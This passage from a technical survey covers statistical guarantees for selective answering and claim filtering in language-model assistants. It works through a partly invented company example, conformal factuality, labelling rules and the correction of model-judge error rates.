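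The repair, called SC-LEC, starts from a strict threshold certified as safe on separate data, then allows a limited search beyond it. How far the search can go depends on the safety margin, which is coverage multiplied by the gap between the limit and the selective risk. At a threshold of 0.9, the company's margin is 0.4 × (5% − 2%), or 1.2 percentage points. Even if the company knew this margin exactly, the less restrictive version of the repair would let it search only ten answers beyond the 400 that pass this threshold in a calibration set of 1,000.

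The repair helped more with a 20% limit and a more accurate model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice question set, it raised one 32-billion-parameter model's coverage from 67.3% to 77.5%. The error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.8%, and 23% of the added answers were wrong. On TriviaQA, the same model's coverage rose only from 37.2% to 39.0%. *Learn then Test* released more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons and fewer in six, and it also gives a guarantee for the particular threshold in use. Fixed-sequence testing therefore looks like the better choice for a single threshold on a support score.

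### Bounds for partly wrong outputs

Clopper–Pearson applies only when each answer is either right or wrong. If a system extracts the fields of an invoice and the loss is the share of fields it gets wrong, the operator needs a bound for values between 0 and 1. Kotte compares three such bounds. Let $\hat R$ be the mean and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance of the loss among the released outputs, and let $L=\ln(2/\delta)$.

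$$\text{Hoeffding: } \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{L}{2n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Bernstein: } \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2L}{n}}+\frac{7L}{3(n-1)}$$

Hoeffding's bound doesn't use the variance of the losses, so it has to hold for the largest possible variance. Bernstein's bound is tighter when losses vary little, but its last term is large in small samples.

The third method works like a series of bets that the risk is below α. The operator starts with a wealth of 1 and, for each released output with loss $r$, multiplies it by $1+\kappa(\alpha-r)$, where $\kappa$ is the stake. If the true risk were α or more, the bets would not favor the operator, and the wealth would reach $1/\delta$ with probability at most δ. A threshold therefore passes if the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 in the running example. At a threshold of 0.9, with a fixed stake of 0.5, each supported answer multiplies the wealth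 by 1.025 and each unsupported one by 0.525. After 392 supported and 8 unsupported answers, the wealth is about 92, so the threshold passes. At a threshold of 0.8, even the best fixed stake, chosen in hindsight, would raise the wealth to only about 7.

| Threshold | Clopper–Pearson | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| 0.8 | 4.8% | 6.8% | 8.9% |

Neither Bernstein nor Hoeffding would certify any of the company's thresholds at 5%, so an operator with right-or-wrong labels should use Clopper–Pearson.

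Kotte tested the three general bounds on 716 combinations of model, data set, score and risk target, with targets up to 20% and δ = 10%. Hoeffding certified a threshold for 51 combinations, Bernstein for 72 and betting for 80. The risk on the test data stayed within the target for every certified threshold. Over five random splits of the data, each method had one violation, out of 261 certified cases for Hoeffding, 361 for Bernstein and 409 for betting. When only 10% of the data was used for calibration, Hoeffding certified 1.1% of combinations, Bernstein 1.9% and betting 4.2%.

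The methods rank differently at looser targets. At a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, while betting certified 41 and Bernstein 35. This is because more of the eligible combinations had widely varying losses at that target, and Bernstein's extra term outweighed its advantage.

The totals at strict targets are low partly because many models had a base risk far above the target, which forces heavy abstention whatever the bound. The scan may also have contributed. Kotte starts at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 outputs and stops at the first failure. But at a 10% target, the Hoeffding bound requires 150 outputs even with no errors, and the betting bound requires about 50. Any combination whose first threshold released fewer than its bound requires would fail immediately. Starting at a looser threshold might have certified more and changed the gaps between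 the methods.

### How many labelled answers to collect

A valid procedure may still approve nothing, so before paying for labels the operator should estimate the chance that a good threshold will pass. Priye and colleagues call this chance availability. Let $e^*$ be the largest number of errors that passes, from the identity above. If the true selective risk is $r$, then

$$\text{availability}=F(e^*;n,r).$$

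To pass at a threshold of 0.8, the company can have at most 20 unsupported answers among 600 released answers. If the true risk is 3.3%, a new sample of that size would pass only 56% of the time. To raise this to 80%, the company would need roughly 950 released answers, which at 60% coverage means labelling about 1,600.

Priye and colleagues give figures for a 10% limit, δ = 5% and 80% availability. When the operator certifies several groups at once, such as question types, each group has to pass with its own share of δ.

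| Groups | True selective risk | Released examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to fifty multiplies the number of released examples each group needs by only 2.5, although the total comes to 22,500. The gap between the true risk and the limit matters far more. With fifty groups, each group needs 30 times as many examples if the true risk is 9% rather than 5%. An operator whose system has a true risk just below the limit will often do better to raise the threshold or improve the score than to collect more labels.

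These figures count released examples, and a random sample may contain fewer than expected. In one small case, Priye and colleagues predicted coverage of 0.500 from the expected number of released examples, but the exact expected coverage was 0.276. Planning for some extra labels is safer.

The smallest sample that can pass is one with no errors. The condition is then $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$, so

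$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% risk limit at δ = 5%, the test requires 59 released answers with no errors, and for a 1% limit it requires 299. If one error is allowed, the 5% limit requires 93 answers. A sample of 59 takes little effort to collect, but a system whose true risk is below the 5% limit can easily fail the test. A system with a true risk of 1% has a 55% chance of passing, and one with a true risk of 3.3% has only a 14% chance.

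If an operator finds one error in 59 answers, then labels 34 more and tries to pass at 93, the guarantee no longer holds. A system with a true risk of 5% would pass at one of the two stages 7.5% of the time, not 5%. The operator should fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

### What a validation report should state

A report should let a reader recompute the bound and see which choices the operator made before looking at the labels. The company's report might read as follows. The test-set figures are new and, like the rest of the example, invented.

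| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | An answer that the company's documents do not support, according to human labellers |
| System | Versions of the language model, the scoring method, the search system and the documents |
| Calibration data | 1,000 answers sampled at random from the assistant's use over a stated period; none used to build or choose the score |
| Limit | At most 5% of released answers unsupported, δ = 5% |
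| Procedure, fixed in advance | Clopper–Pearson; test 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and no threshold, in that order; stop at the first failure |
| Tests | 0.9: 8 of 400, bound 3.6%, pass. 0.8: 20 of 600, bound 4.8%, pass. 0.7: 38 of 750, bound 6.6%, fail |
| Operating point | 0.8, with 60% coverage and an observed selective risk of 3.3% |
| Test data | 500 further answers; 290 released, 11 unsupported (3.8%) |
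| Scope | Average over released answers, for questions from the same source and an unchanged system |

The company should report the failed test, because a reader who sees only the result for 0.8 cannot tell whether the company tried one threshold or fifty. It should also list any earlier attempts on the same data with other scores or prompts.

The 95% guarantee means that the procedure approves an unsafe threshold for at most 5% of calibration sets. It doesn't mean that this particular threshold has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low error rate was beforehand. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are correct.

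The test set's error rate of 3.8% (11 errors in 290 answers) agrees with the calibration result, but its upper bound is 6.2%, so the test set alone could not have certified the threshold. This does not invalidate the certificate, because a smaller sample gives a looser bound. If 25 of the 290 answers (8.6%) had been unsupported, the company should have checked for a mistake in the scoring, the labels or the split before releasing answers under the new threshold.

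## Withholding single claims instead of the whole answer

The guarantees in the previous section apply to each answer as a whole. This suits short answers, but a long one may contain nine sound claims and one false one, and withholding all ten loses most of what the user wanted. A system can instead score each claim and delete only those that score below a threshold. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a way to set that threshold, and most later methods build on it.

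### How conformal factuality sets the threshold

The operator starts with $n$ calibration answers and a target $\alpha$, which here limits the share of all answers that still contain an unsupported claim after filtering.

1. A language model splits each answer into claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a support score.
3. People label each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. For each answer, the operator records the highest score of any unsupported claim. If every claim is supported, the recorded value is minus infinity.
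5. The operator sorts the $n$ values from lowest to highest and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th as the threshold.

In use, the system keeps only the claims that score above the threshold, and a language model joins them into prose.

Suppose the company does this with 19 answers and $\alpha$ = 10%. Sixteen answers have no unsupported claims, so their values are minus infinity. In the other three, the highest-scoring unsupported claims score 0.45, 0.72 and 0.91. Since $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, the threshold is the 18th smallest value, 0.72. Filtering at 0.72 removes every unsupported claim from two of the three answers, but the third keeps the claim that scored 0.91.

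The method works because a new answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the company ranks its value with the 19 calibration values. The new answer keeps an unsupported claim only if its value is above the 18th calibration value and so takes one of the top two places. The chance of that is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. With $\alpha$ = 5% the company would have to use the 19th value, 0.91. With $\alpha$ = 4% the company would need a 20th calibration value, which does not exist, so the system would have to delete every claim.

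The guarantee is therefore

$$P(\text{every retained claim is supported}) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the probability is an average over calibration sets and new questions. It does not apply to each question or to the particular threshold the company ends up with. With 19 calibration answers and no tied scores, there is a 42% chance that the threshold's true rate of fully supported answers is below 90%. With 1,000 answers, the true rate would usually be within two percentage points of 90%. The proof also assumes that the model that joins the claims neither adds nor drops any.

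Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three data sets. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported it. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Before filtering, fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

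### Empty answers count as supported

An answer counts as fully supported if the filter deletes every claim in it, because no unsupported claim remains. A system that deleted every claim would therefore meet any target. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter reduced a biography to a statement of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine, which counts as a success under the guarantee.

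Let $N$ be the event that at least one claim remains, and $S$ the event that every remaining claim is supported. Then

$$P(S) = 1 - P(N) + P(N)\,P(S \mid N).$$

The guarantee covers $P(S)$, the probability that an answer contains no unsupported claims, and an empty answer counts towards it. Users who receive an answer care about $P(S \mid N)$, the same probability among non-empty answers. If half the answers are empty and 90% of the rest are fully supported, $P(S)$ is 95% but $P(S \mid N)$ is 90%.

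When each answer contains one claim, conformal factuality is the same rule as the conformal risk control described in the previous section, so a 95% target does not keep selective risk to 5%. If each of the 1,000 answers in the running example were a single claim, and errors were spread evenly within each band, the system would release about 789 answers, and 6.2% of those would be unsupported.

In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh (*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*) measured both quantities in systems with agentic retrieval. In these systems, the language model looks at the results of each search and decides whether to search again, with a limit of three searches in this study. It then writes an answer and splits it into claims. To score a claim, the system multiplies each passage's similarity to the search query that found it by the passage's similarity to the claim, and uses the highest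 product.

Rehman and Yeh ran two models on 60 questions from each of three data sets. They randomly split each set of 60 into 30 calibration and 30 test questions, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives their average results at a 95% target, except for the last column, which is calculated from those averages using the formula above.

| Model and data set | Fully supported before filtering | Non-empty after filtering | Claims kept | Fully supported, non-empty only | Fully supported, counting empty answers |
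|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.3% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9% | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8% | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% | 96.7% |

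All six systems meet the 95% target when empty answers count as supported. Among non-empty answers, only two do.

A looser target may be a better choice. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the averages work out as follows for every 100 questions.

| Target | Non-empty and fully supported | Contains an unsupported claim | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
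| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target halves the number of answers with an unsupported claim and loses only three fully supported ones. Going from 90% to 95% prevents six more bad answers but loses 28 good ones. Part of this loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 answers, a 95% target selects the 30th value, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the set determines the threshold. The score probably also contributes, since similarity is weak evidence of support.

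These results are rough because all 100 splits reuse the same 60 answers and because each model labelled the claims in its own answers. "Supported" therefore means that the model that wrote the claim also labelled it as supported.

Even a non-empty, fully supported answer can fail to answer the question. For example, "The handbook has a section on leave" doesn't tell an employee how many days they get. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring sufficient correctness, the share of outputs with enough correct information to recover the answer. A second version counts only questions for which the unfiltered answer was already sufficient, so any loss comes from the filter, not the model. They found that filtering at high targets often left little useful information, and that small entailment checkers scored claims at least as well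 as language models asked for a confidence score, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Making a claim less specific

A system can make a low-confidence detail vaguer instead of deleting it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) call this selective abstraction in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* Their system splits an answer into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, the model writes a series of increasingly vague versions and rates those too. The system uses the most specific version that passes, or drops the claim if none does. For example, "the allowance rose to 25 days in March" might become "the allowance rose to 25 days this year", and then "the allowance rose this year".

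This requires new definitions of risk and coverage. Risk is the share of an answer's claims for which a fact-checking program finds no support in Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim $c$ by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\ln |E_c|}{\ln |E|},$$

where $|E|$ is the number of things of the relevant kind and $|E_c|$ the number that fit the claim. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

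The researchers compared selective abstraction with deletion on five models and two prompt sets: FactScore, which asks for biographies, and LongFact, which asks for long answers on 38 subjects. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Abstraction reduced the area in all ten comparisons, by an average of 20.7% on FactScore and 13.2% on LongFact. Part of the gain comes simply from rewriting doubtful claims. When the model could rewrite each one freely, without the ordered series of versions, abstraction's average advantage fell to 7–8%.

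Abstraction cannot make up for a poor confidence score. On FactScore, the area under the curve for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.71 to 0.59, so at least 59% of the claims, averaged along the curve, were still unsupported.

For each calibration claim, Goren and colleagues find the lowest threshold at which the system would select a correct version. They then set the threshold to a quantile of these values. When they used 30% of the prompts for calibration, the average risk on the rest came close to the target, although individual runs varied. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the calibration set holds less information than its number of claims suggests.

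Goren and colleagues also examine what happens when the data change after calibration. In their main results, the same five models had an average area of 0.26 on LongFact and 0.47 on FactScore with deletion. A confidence threshold that met a risk limit on LongFact would therefore probably let through more errors on FactScore, so an operator should recalibrate it.

### What the user and the reviewer receive

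Suppose an employee asks whether unused leave carries over to the next year. The assistant answers with three claims, all true and in the handbook.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Staff can carry over up to five days | 0.95 |
| A manager has to approve this in advance | 0.62 |
| The days expire at the end of March | 0.90 |

If the company scores an answer by its lowest claim and abstains below 0.8, the system withholds this answer. The employee waits, and a reviewer sees all three claims together. If the system instead deletes claims that score 0.72 or below, the employee immediately reads that staff can carry over five days, which expire in March. Each remaining claim is supported, so the answer counts as a success, but an employee who relies on it may not ask for approval and could lose the days.

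The same thing can happen with real answers. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes and added that it could not tell which one the user meant. Some of the details were false. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, so a reader would not know that the name is ambiguous.

A system that deletes claims should mark each gap so that the user knows something is missing, as they would if the whole answer were withheld. It should also keep the deleted claims so that reviewers can check them. Reviewing one doubtful claim may take less time than reviewing a whole answer, provided the reviewer can see the surrounding text. If deletion leaves an answer empty, it should go to review like any other abstention.

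The company could also have labellers read each filtered answer as a whole and mark it wrong if it misleads. The fixed-sequence tests from the previous section can then limit the share of non-empty answers that are wrong in this wider sense. This requires more labelling, because each candidate threshold produces a different text.

### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting a claim can also make a later one meaningless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that computes the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two results equal. Ordinary filtering deletes the second computation but keeps the step that refers to it.

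Their method requires each retained claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter then chooses among sets that contain every claim their members depend on, and it is calibrated on these sets instead of on single claims. On competition mathematics problems, the method met a 90% target under this stricter requirement and kept at least 80% of the claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) uses similar graphs for scientific text.

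The graph keeps a claim together with the steps it needs, but not necessarily with the conditions that limit it. "Staff can carry over up to five days" does not depend on the sentence about approval the way a calculation depends on an earlier result. The company could itself add links from rules to their conditions, so that the filter never keeps a rule without them.

### Adapting the guarantee to the prompt

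A single threshold can work well on common subjects and badly on rare ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested Mohri and Hashimoto's method on biographies and found that its error rate varied with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. They instead use quantile regression to fit a threshold that depends on features of the prompt. If the features are membership in chosen groups, such as topics, the guarantee holds within each group, though still on average over calibration sets. The new thresholds kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also makes the threshold depend on the prompt and reports better reliability within subgroups.

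Cherian and colleagues also varied the promised probability that an answer contains no unsupported claims, so that the system would keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. But a 63% guarantee allows a 37% chance of an unsupported claim, which is a lot for medical advice. The probability may be more useful for deciding which answers to send to a reviewer than for labeling answers for patients.

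A better score reduces the conflict between the two aims. Cherian and colleagues learned a combination of four existing scores, which raised the share of claims kept at a fixed 90% target from 24% to 39%.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) selects among complete answers instead of editing them. The system draws several answers to the same question and multiplies the claim scores within each. It discards answers whose product is below a calibrated threshold, then picks at random from the rest, with abstention as an extra option of fixed weight $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 5% and 2 of 20 answers meet the threshold, the system abstains with probability $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1)$, or 34%. If none do, it always abstains.

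The user receives either an answer that the model wrote in one piece or no answer, so the filter cannot remove a condition and leave the rule it qualifies. Emmenegger and colleagues report that this gives more useful outputs than deleting claims does at the same target, especially in mathematics, where steps depend on each other. The method needs several generations per question. Their guarantee also counts every abstention as correct, so an operator still has to report how often the system abstains and how many of the answers it gives are wrong.

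## Labels for the validation set: people, model judges and shared errors

The company's certificate limits the share of released answers that labellers mark as unsupported. If the labellers miss some unsupported answers, or apply a looser rule than employees would, the company can calculate everything correctly and still break its promise. One doubtful label can also decide the result, because at a threshold of 0.8 the test passes with 20 unsupported answers in 600 and fails with 21.

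### Writing the rule

Labellers need rulings on the doubtful cases before they start. A strict rule for the company might include these.

| Case | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Partial support | The handbook gives 20 days of leave. The answer says 20 days plus your birthday. | Unsupported |
| Necessary inference | One page gives 20 days, another gives half-time staff half of that. The answer says 10 days. | Supported |
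| Plausible inference | The handbook requires a manager's approval. The answer adds that this usually takes a week. | Unsupported |
| Missing condition | The answer says five days carry over and omits the manager's approval. | Unsupported |
| Conflicting sources | The handbook says 20 days and a newer notice says 25. The answer says 25. | Supported only if the rule ranks notices above the handbook |

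An operator could defend other rulings. Amazon's two tiers, for instance, already treat reasonable inferences differently.

Labellers can easily miss a conflict between documents, because they may see only one of them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents stop when they should. In one task, an agent must confirm that a file is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. The file's metadata gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives it as 2025, and the agent is correct only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. A labeller who saw only the file would mark the briefing as supported. Labellers should therefore be able to search all the documents the rule covers, including those the assistant did not retrieve.

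Some teams give partial credit. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored an answer 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or contained a factual conflict. Suppose 12 of the company's 580 supported answers would have received 0.5. Counting them as unsupported raises selective risk from 3.3% to 5.3%. Counting each as half an error gives 4.3%, but Clopper–Pearson then no longer applies. The company has to choose between these methods before it sees the counts, because afterwards it will know which one passes.

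### How closely people agree

When errors are rare, two people can agree on almost every answer and still disagree about many of the errors. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of the 600 released answers as unsupported, but only 14 of these are the same answers. They agree on 588 answers, or 98%. If each had marked 20 at random, they would have agreed on 93.6%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance:

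$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e} = \frac{0.980-0.936}{1-0.936} = 0.69.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators score each of 1,994 answers. The annotators first had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.80, which researchers conventionally regard as very good. But the annotators compared each answer with a reference answer, which is probably easier than searching a set of documents for support.

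The company's two annotators disagree on 12 answers, or 2% of the total. If one objection is enough to count an answer as unsupported, there are 26 unsupported answers and the threshold fails at the 5% limit. If both must object, there are 14 and the threshold passes. With a limit of 1%, the disputed answers alone would be twice the limit. Liu and colleagues found a similar spread when three people independently checked the same 100 pairs of tasks and rated 94%, 96% and 98% of them as well designed.

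Even rare labelling mistakes matter when the error limit is 1%. If a labeller wrongly marks one in 200 sound answers as unsupported, a perfect assistant has only a 22% chance of passing with the minimum sample of 299 released answers. If labellers instead miss 30% of unsupported answers, a true error rate of 1.4% is measured as 1.0%.

Two people should label each answer separately, and a third should settle disagreements and add each new ruling to the written labeling rule. Rechecking only the answers marked unsupported can lower the count of unsupported answers but never raise it, so the team should also recheck a random sample of the others.

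### Correcting a judge's count

Human labels are slow and expensive, so many teams use a model judge. Suppose the labels in the running example came from a judge that catches 60% of unsupported answers and never flags a supported one. If it counted the 20 errors above 0.8, the expected true number is 20 / 0.6, or about 33, which is 5.6% of the 600 released answers. The company would have certified the threshold because the upper bound calculated from the judge's labels was 4.8%, although the true rate is probably above 5%.

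The general correction also allows for false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the judge flags. Its sensitivity $q$ is the share of unsupported answers that it flags, and its specificity $v$ is the share of supported answers that it leaves alone. If the true error rate is $r$, then

$$p = qr + (1-v)(1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{p+v-1}{q+v-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add a confidence interval. They treat "correct" as the positive result, which swaps the names of the two rates.

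False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare, because most answers are supported and any of them could be flagged by mistake. If the judge also flagged 2% of supported answers, the same 20 flags would imply a true error rate of 2.3%, well within the limit. If it flagged 4%, the formula would give a negative rate.

A model judge's measured error rates are themselves uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and measured its accuracy on 164 labelled pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. That is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, but with only 94 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. A judge with a false-alarm rate this uncertain could not show whether a system's error rate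 is below 1%, or even below 5%.

The correction also fails if the judge never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, while the automated check reported none. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula divides zero by zero. The judge behind the check had often detected such problems, writing 114 notes about faults in the cart or in order confirmation in a set of 220 conversations. The scoring form had no category for these faults, and the judge filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". The check that blocked releases also didn't use the judge's scores. A judge therefore needs the same written rule as the human labellers, and someone has to test that its verdicts reach the final count.

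### Why average accuracy flatters the judge

The sensitivity and specificity in the formula must come from accepted answers. An unsupported answer scores above 0.8 only if the scorer made a mistake, and a judge that resembles the scorer is likely to make the same mistake. The table adds invented results for such a judge to the human labels of the running example. These results again include no false alarms.

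| Score band | Unsupported, according to people | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 42 | 36 |
| below 0.5 | 60 | 57 |
| all | 140 | 112 |

The judge catches 80% of all unsupported answers but only 35% (7 of 20) of those scoring above 0.8. If the company divides 7 by the overall catch rate of 80%, it estimates 9 errors and a selective risk of 1.5%, when the true risk is 3.3%. With the judge's uncorrected labels, a threshold of 0.7 would pass the fixed-sequence test, although the judge flags only 19 of the 750 answers at that threshold and people find 38 errors.

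Specificity can bias the result in the same direction. The judge will probably raise fewer false alarms about sound answers with high scores than about those with low scores. The average false-alarm rate is then higher than the rate among accepted answers, so the correction subtracts too much.

Kappa over the full set also obscures the problem. This judge's agreement with people has a kappa of 0.87 over all 1,000 answers, which is higher than the kappa between the human annotators in *Judge's Verdict*, but 0.51 over the 600 accepted answers.

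### Measured agreement and shared errors

Han and colleagues compared 54 model judges with three human annotators. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 judges met. Correlation alone is a weak test, because a judge that always scores 0.3 too low can still correlate perfectly. They then grouped each judge with the three annotators and compared its average kappa with the human average. Twenty-seven judges fell within or above the normal human range. The best, Mixtral 8x22B, had a kappa of 0.81, and some much larger and newer models did worse.

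These results support using judges to compare answers of mixed quality. They are weaker evidence for using judges on accepted answers, because the answers tested came from four models, some working without source text, and no support score had filtered out the obvious failures. Mixtral 8x22B was also one of those four models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is closer to the company's problem because it examines errors made with high confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the same 5,003 human-labeled grading decisions to three language models and to decision models, including Jev from the earlier legal test. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. On the panels with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more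 than with people. Some of this may reflect a shared grading convention, since most of the judges marked more strictly than the human raters, but a company that used one of these models to score answers and another to label them would still have the problem of shared errors.

A judge from another company may still share the model's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different providers. When one model marked another's answers by comparing them with its own, it accepted the wrong answers they shared. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's provider. Kim and colleagues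 recommend checking every pair of model and judge against true labels.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten votes from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth 3.5. Between a leading model and a small one the correlation was only 0.07. An operator that scores answers with a small checker might therefore do better to label them with a large model than with another small one, though it would still have to test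 this on its own accepted answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) proves that adding judges helps, even very poor ones, but the proof assumes that their errors are independent once the true label is known.

### Many judge labels and a few human ones

Measuring a judge's sensitivity among released answers takes many human labels. At the 0.8 threshold, only one released answer in 30 is unsupported, so finding 100 unsupported answers means labelling about 3,000, and the sensitivity estimate would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The company would have an 80% chance of certifying the threshold directly from about 950 human labels, without using the judge.

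Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. It takes the judge's error rate on a large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small one. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 accepted answers and flags 200. People label another 600 and find 20 unsupported answers, of which the judge flags 12, with no false alarms. The estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{200}{10{,}000} + \frac{20-12}{600} = 2.0\% + 1.3\% = 3.3\%.$$

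The 600 human labels alone give the same estimate, but with a standard error of 0.73 percentage points instead of 0.49. People would have to label about 1,350 answers to match the precision of the combined estimate. The combined estimate is more precise because the judge and people agree on 12 errors, and only disagreements add to the uncertainty of the small sample. The judge's mistakes, of whatever kind, do not bias the estimate as long as the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the accepted ones.

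In a refinement called PPI++, the estimate is the human average plus a constant $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's average on the large set and its average on the small set (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). The operator picks the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is about zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

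Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test specifically for certification. It converts the limit on the true error rate into a limit on the judge's flags:

$$\alpha' = (1-v) + (q+v-1)\,\alpha.$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 60% and raises no false alarms, a 5% limit on wrong answers becomes a 3% limit on flags. The judge flagged 20 of 600 answers, or 3.3%, which is over that limit. Even if the company knew the sensitivity exactly, the threshold could pass only with 10 flags or fewer. The company has to estimate the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate from human labels, so Feng and colleagues lower the limit further to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

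The next table gives the number of human labels each method needs, as a percentage of the number needed without a judge. The figures follow from the two methods' variance formulas, assuming a true error rate of 3.3%, a 5% limit and unlimited judge labels.

| Judge's sensitivity | False alarms | PPI++ | Feng and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 41% | 155% |
| 80% | 0% | 21% | 58% |
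| 90% | 0% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 1% | 33% | 63% |
| 90% | 2% | 47% | 100% |

With the 60% judge, Feng and colleagues' test needs more human labels than using no judge. A judge that catches 90% of errors gives no advantage in this test if it also flags 2% of sound answers. In their experiments, prediction-powered methods also usually needed less data than the test did. Feng and colleagues still prefer their test because it shows how the judge errs, which helps an operator choose a better judge.

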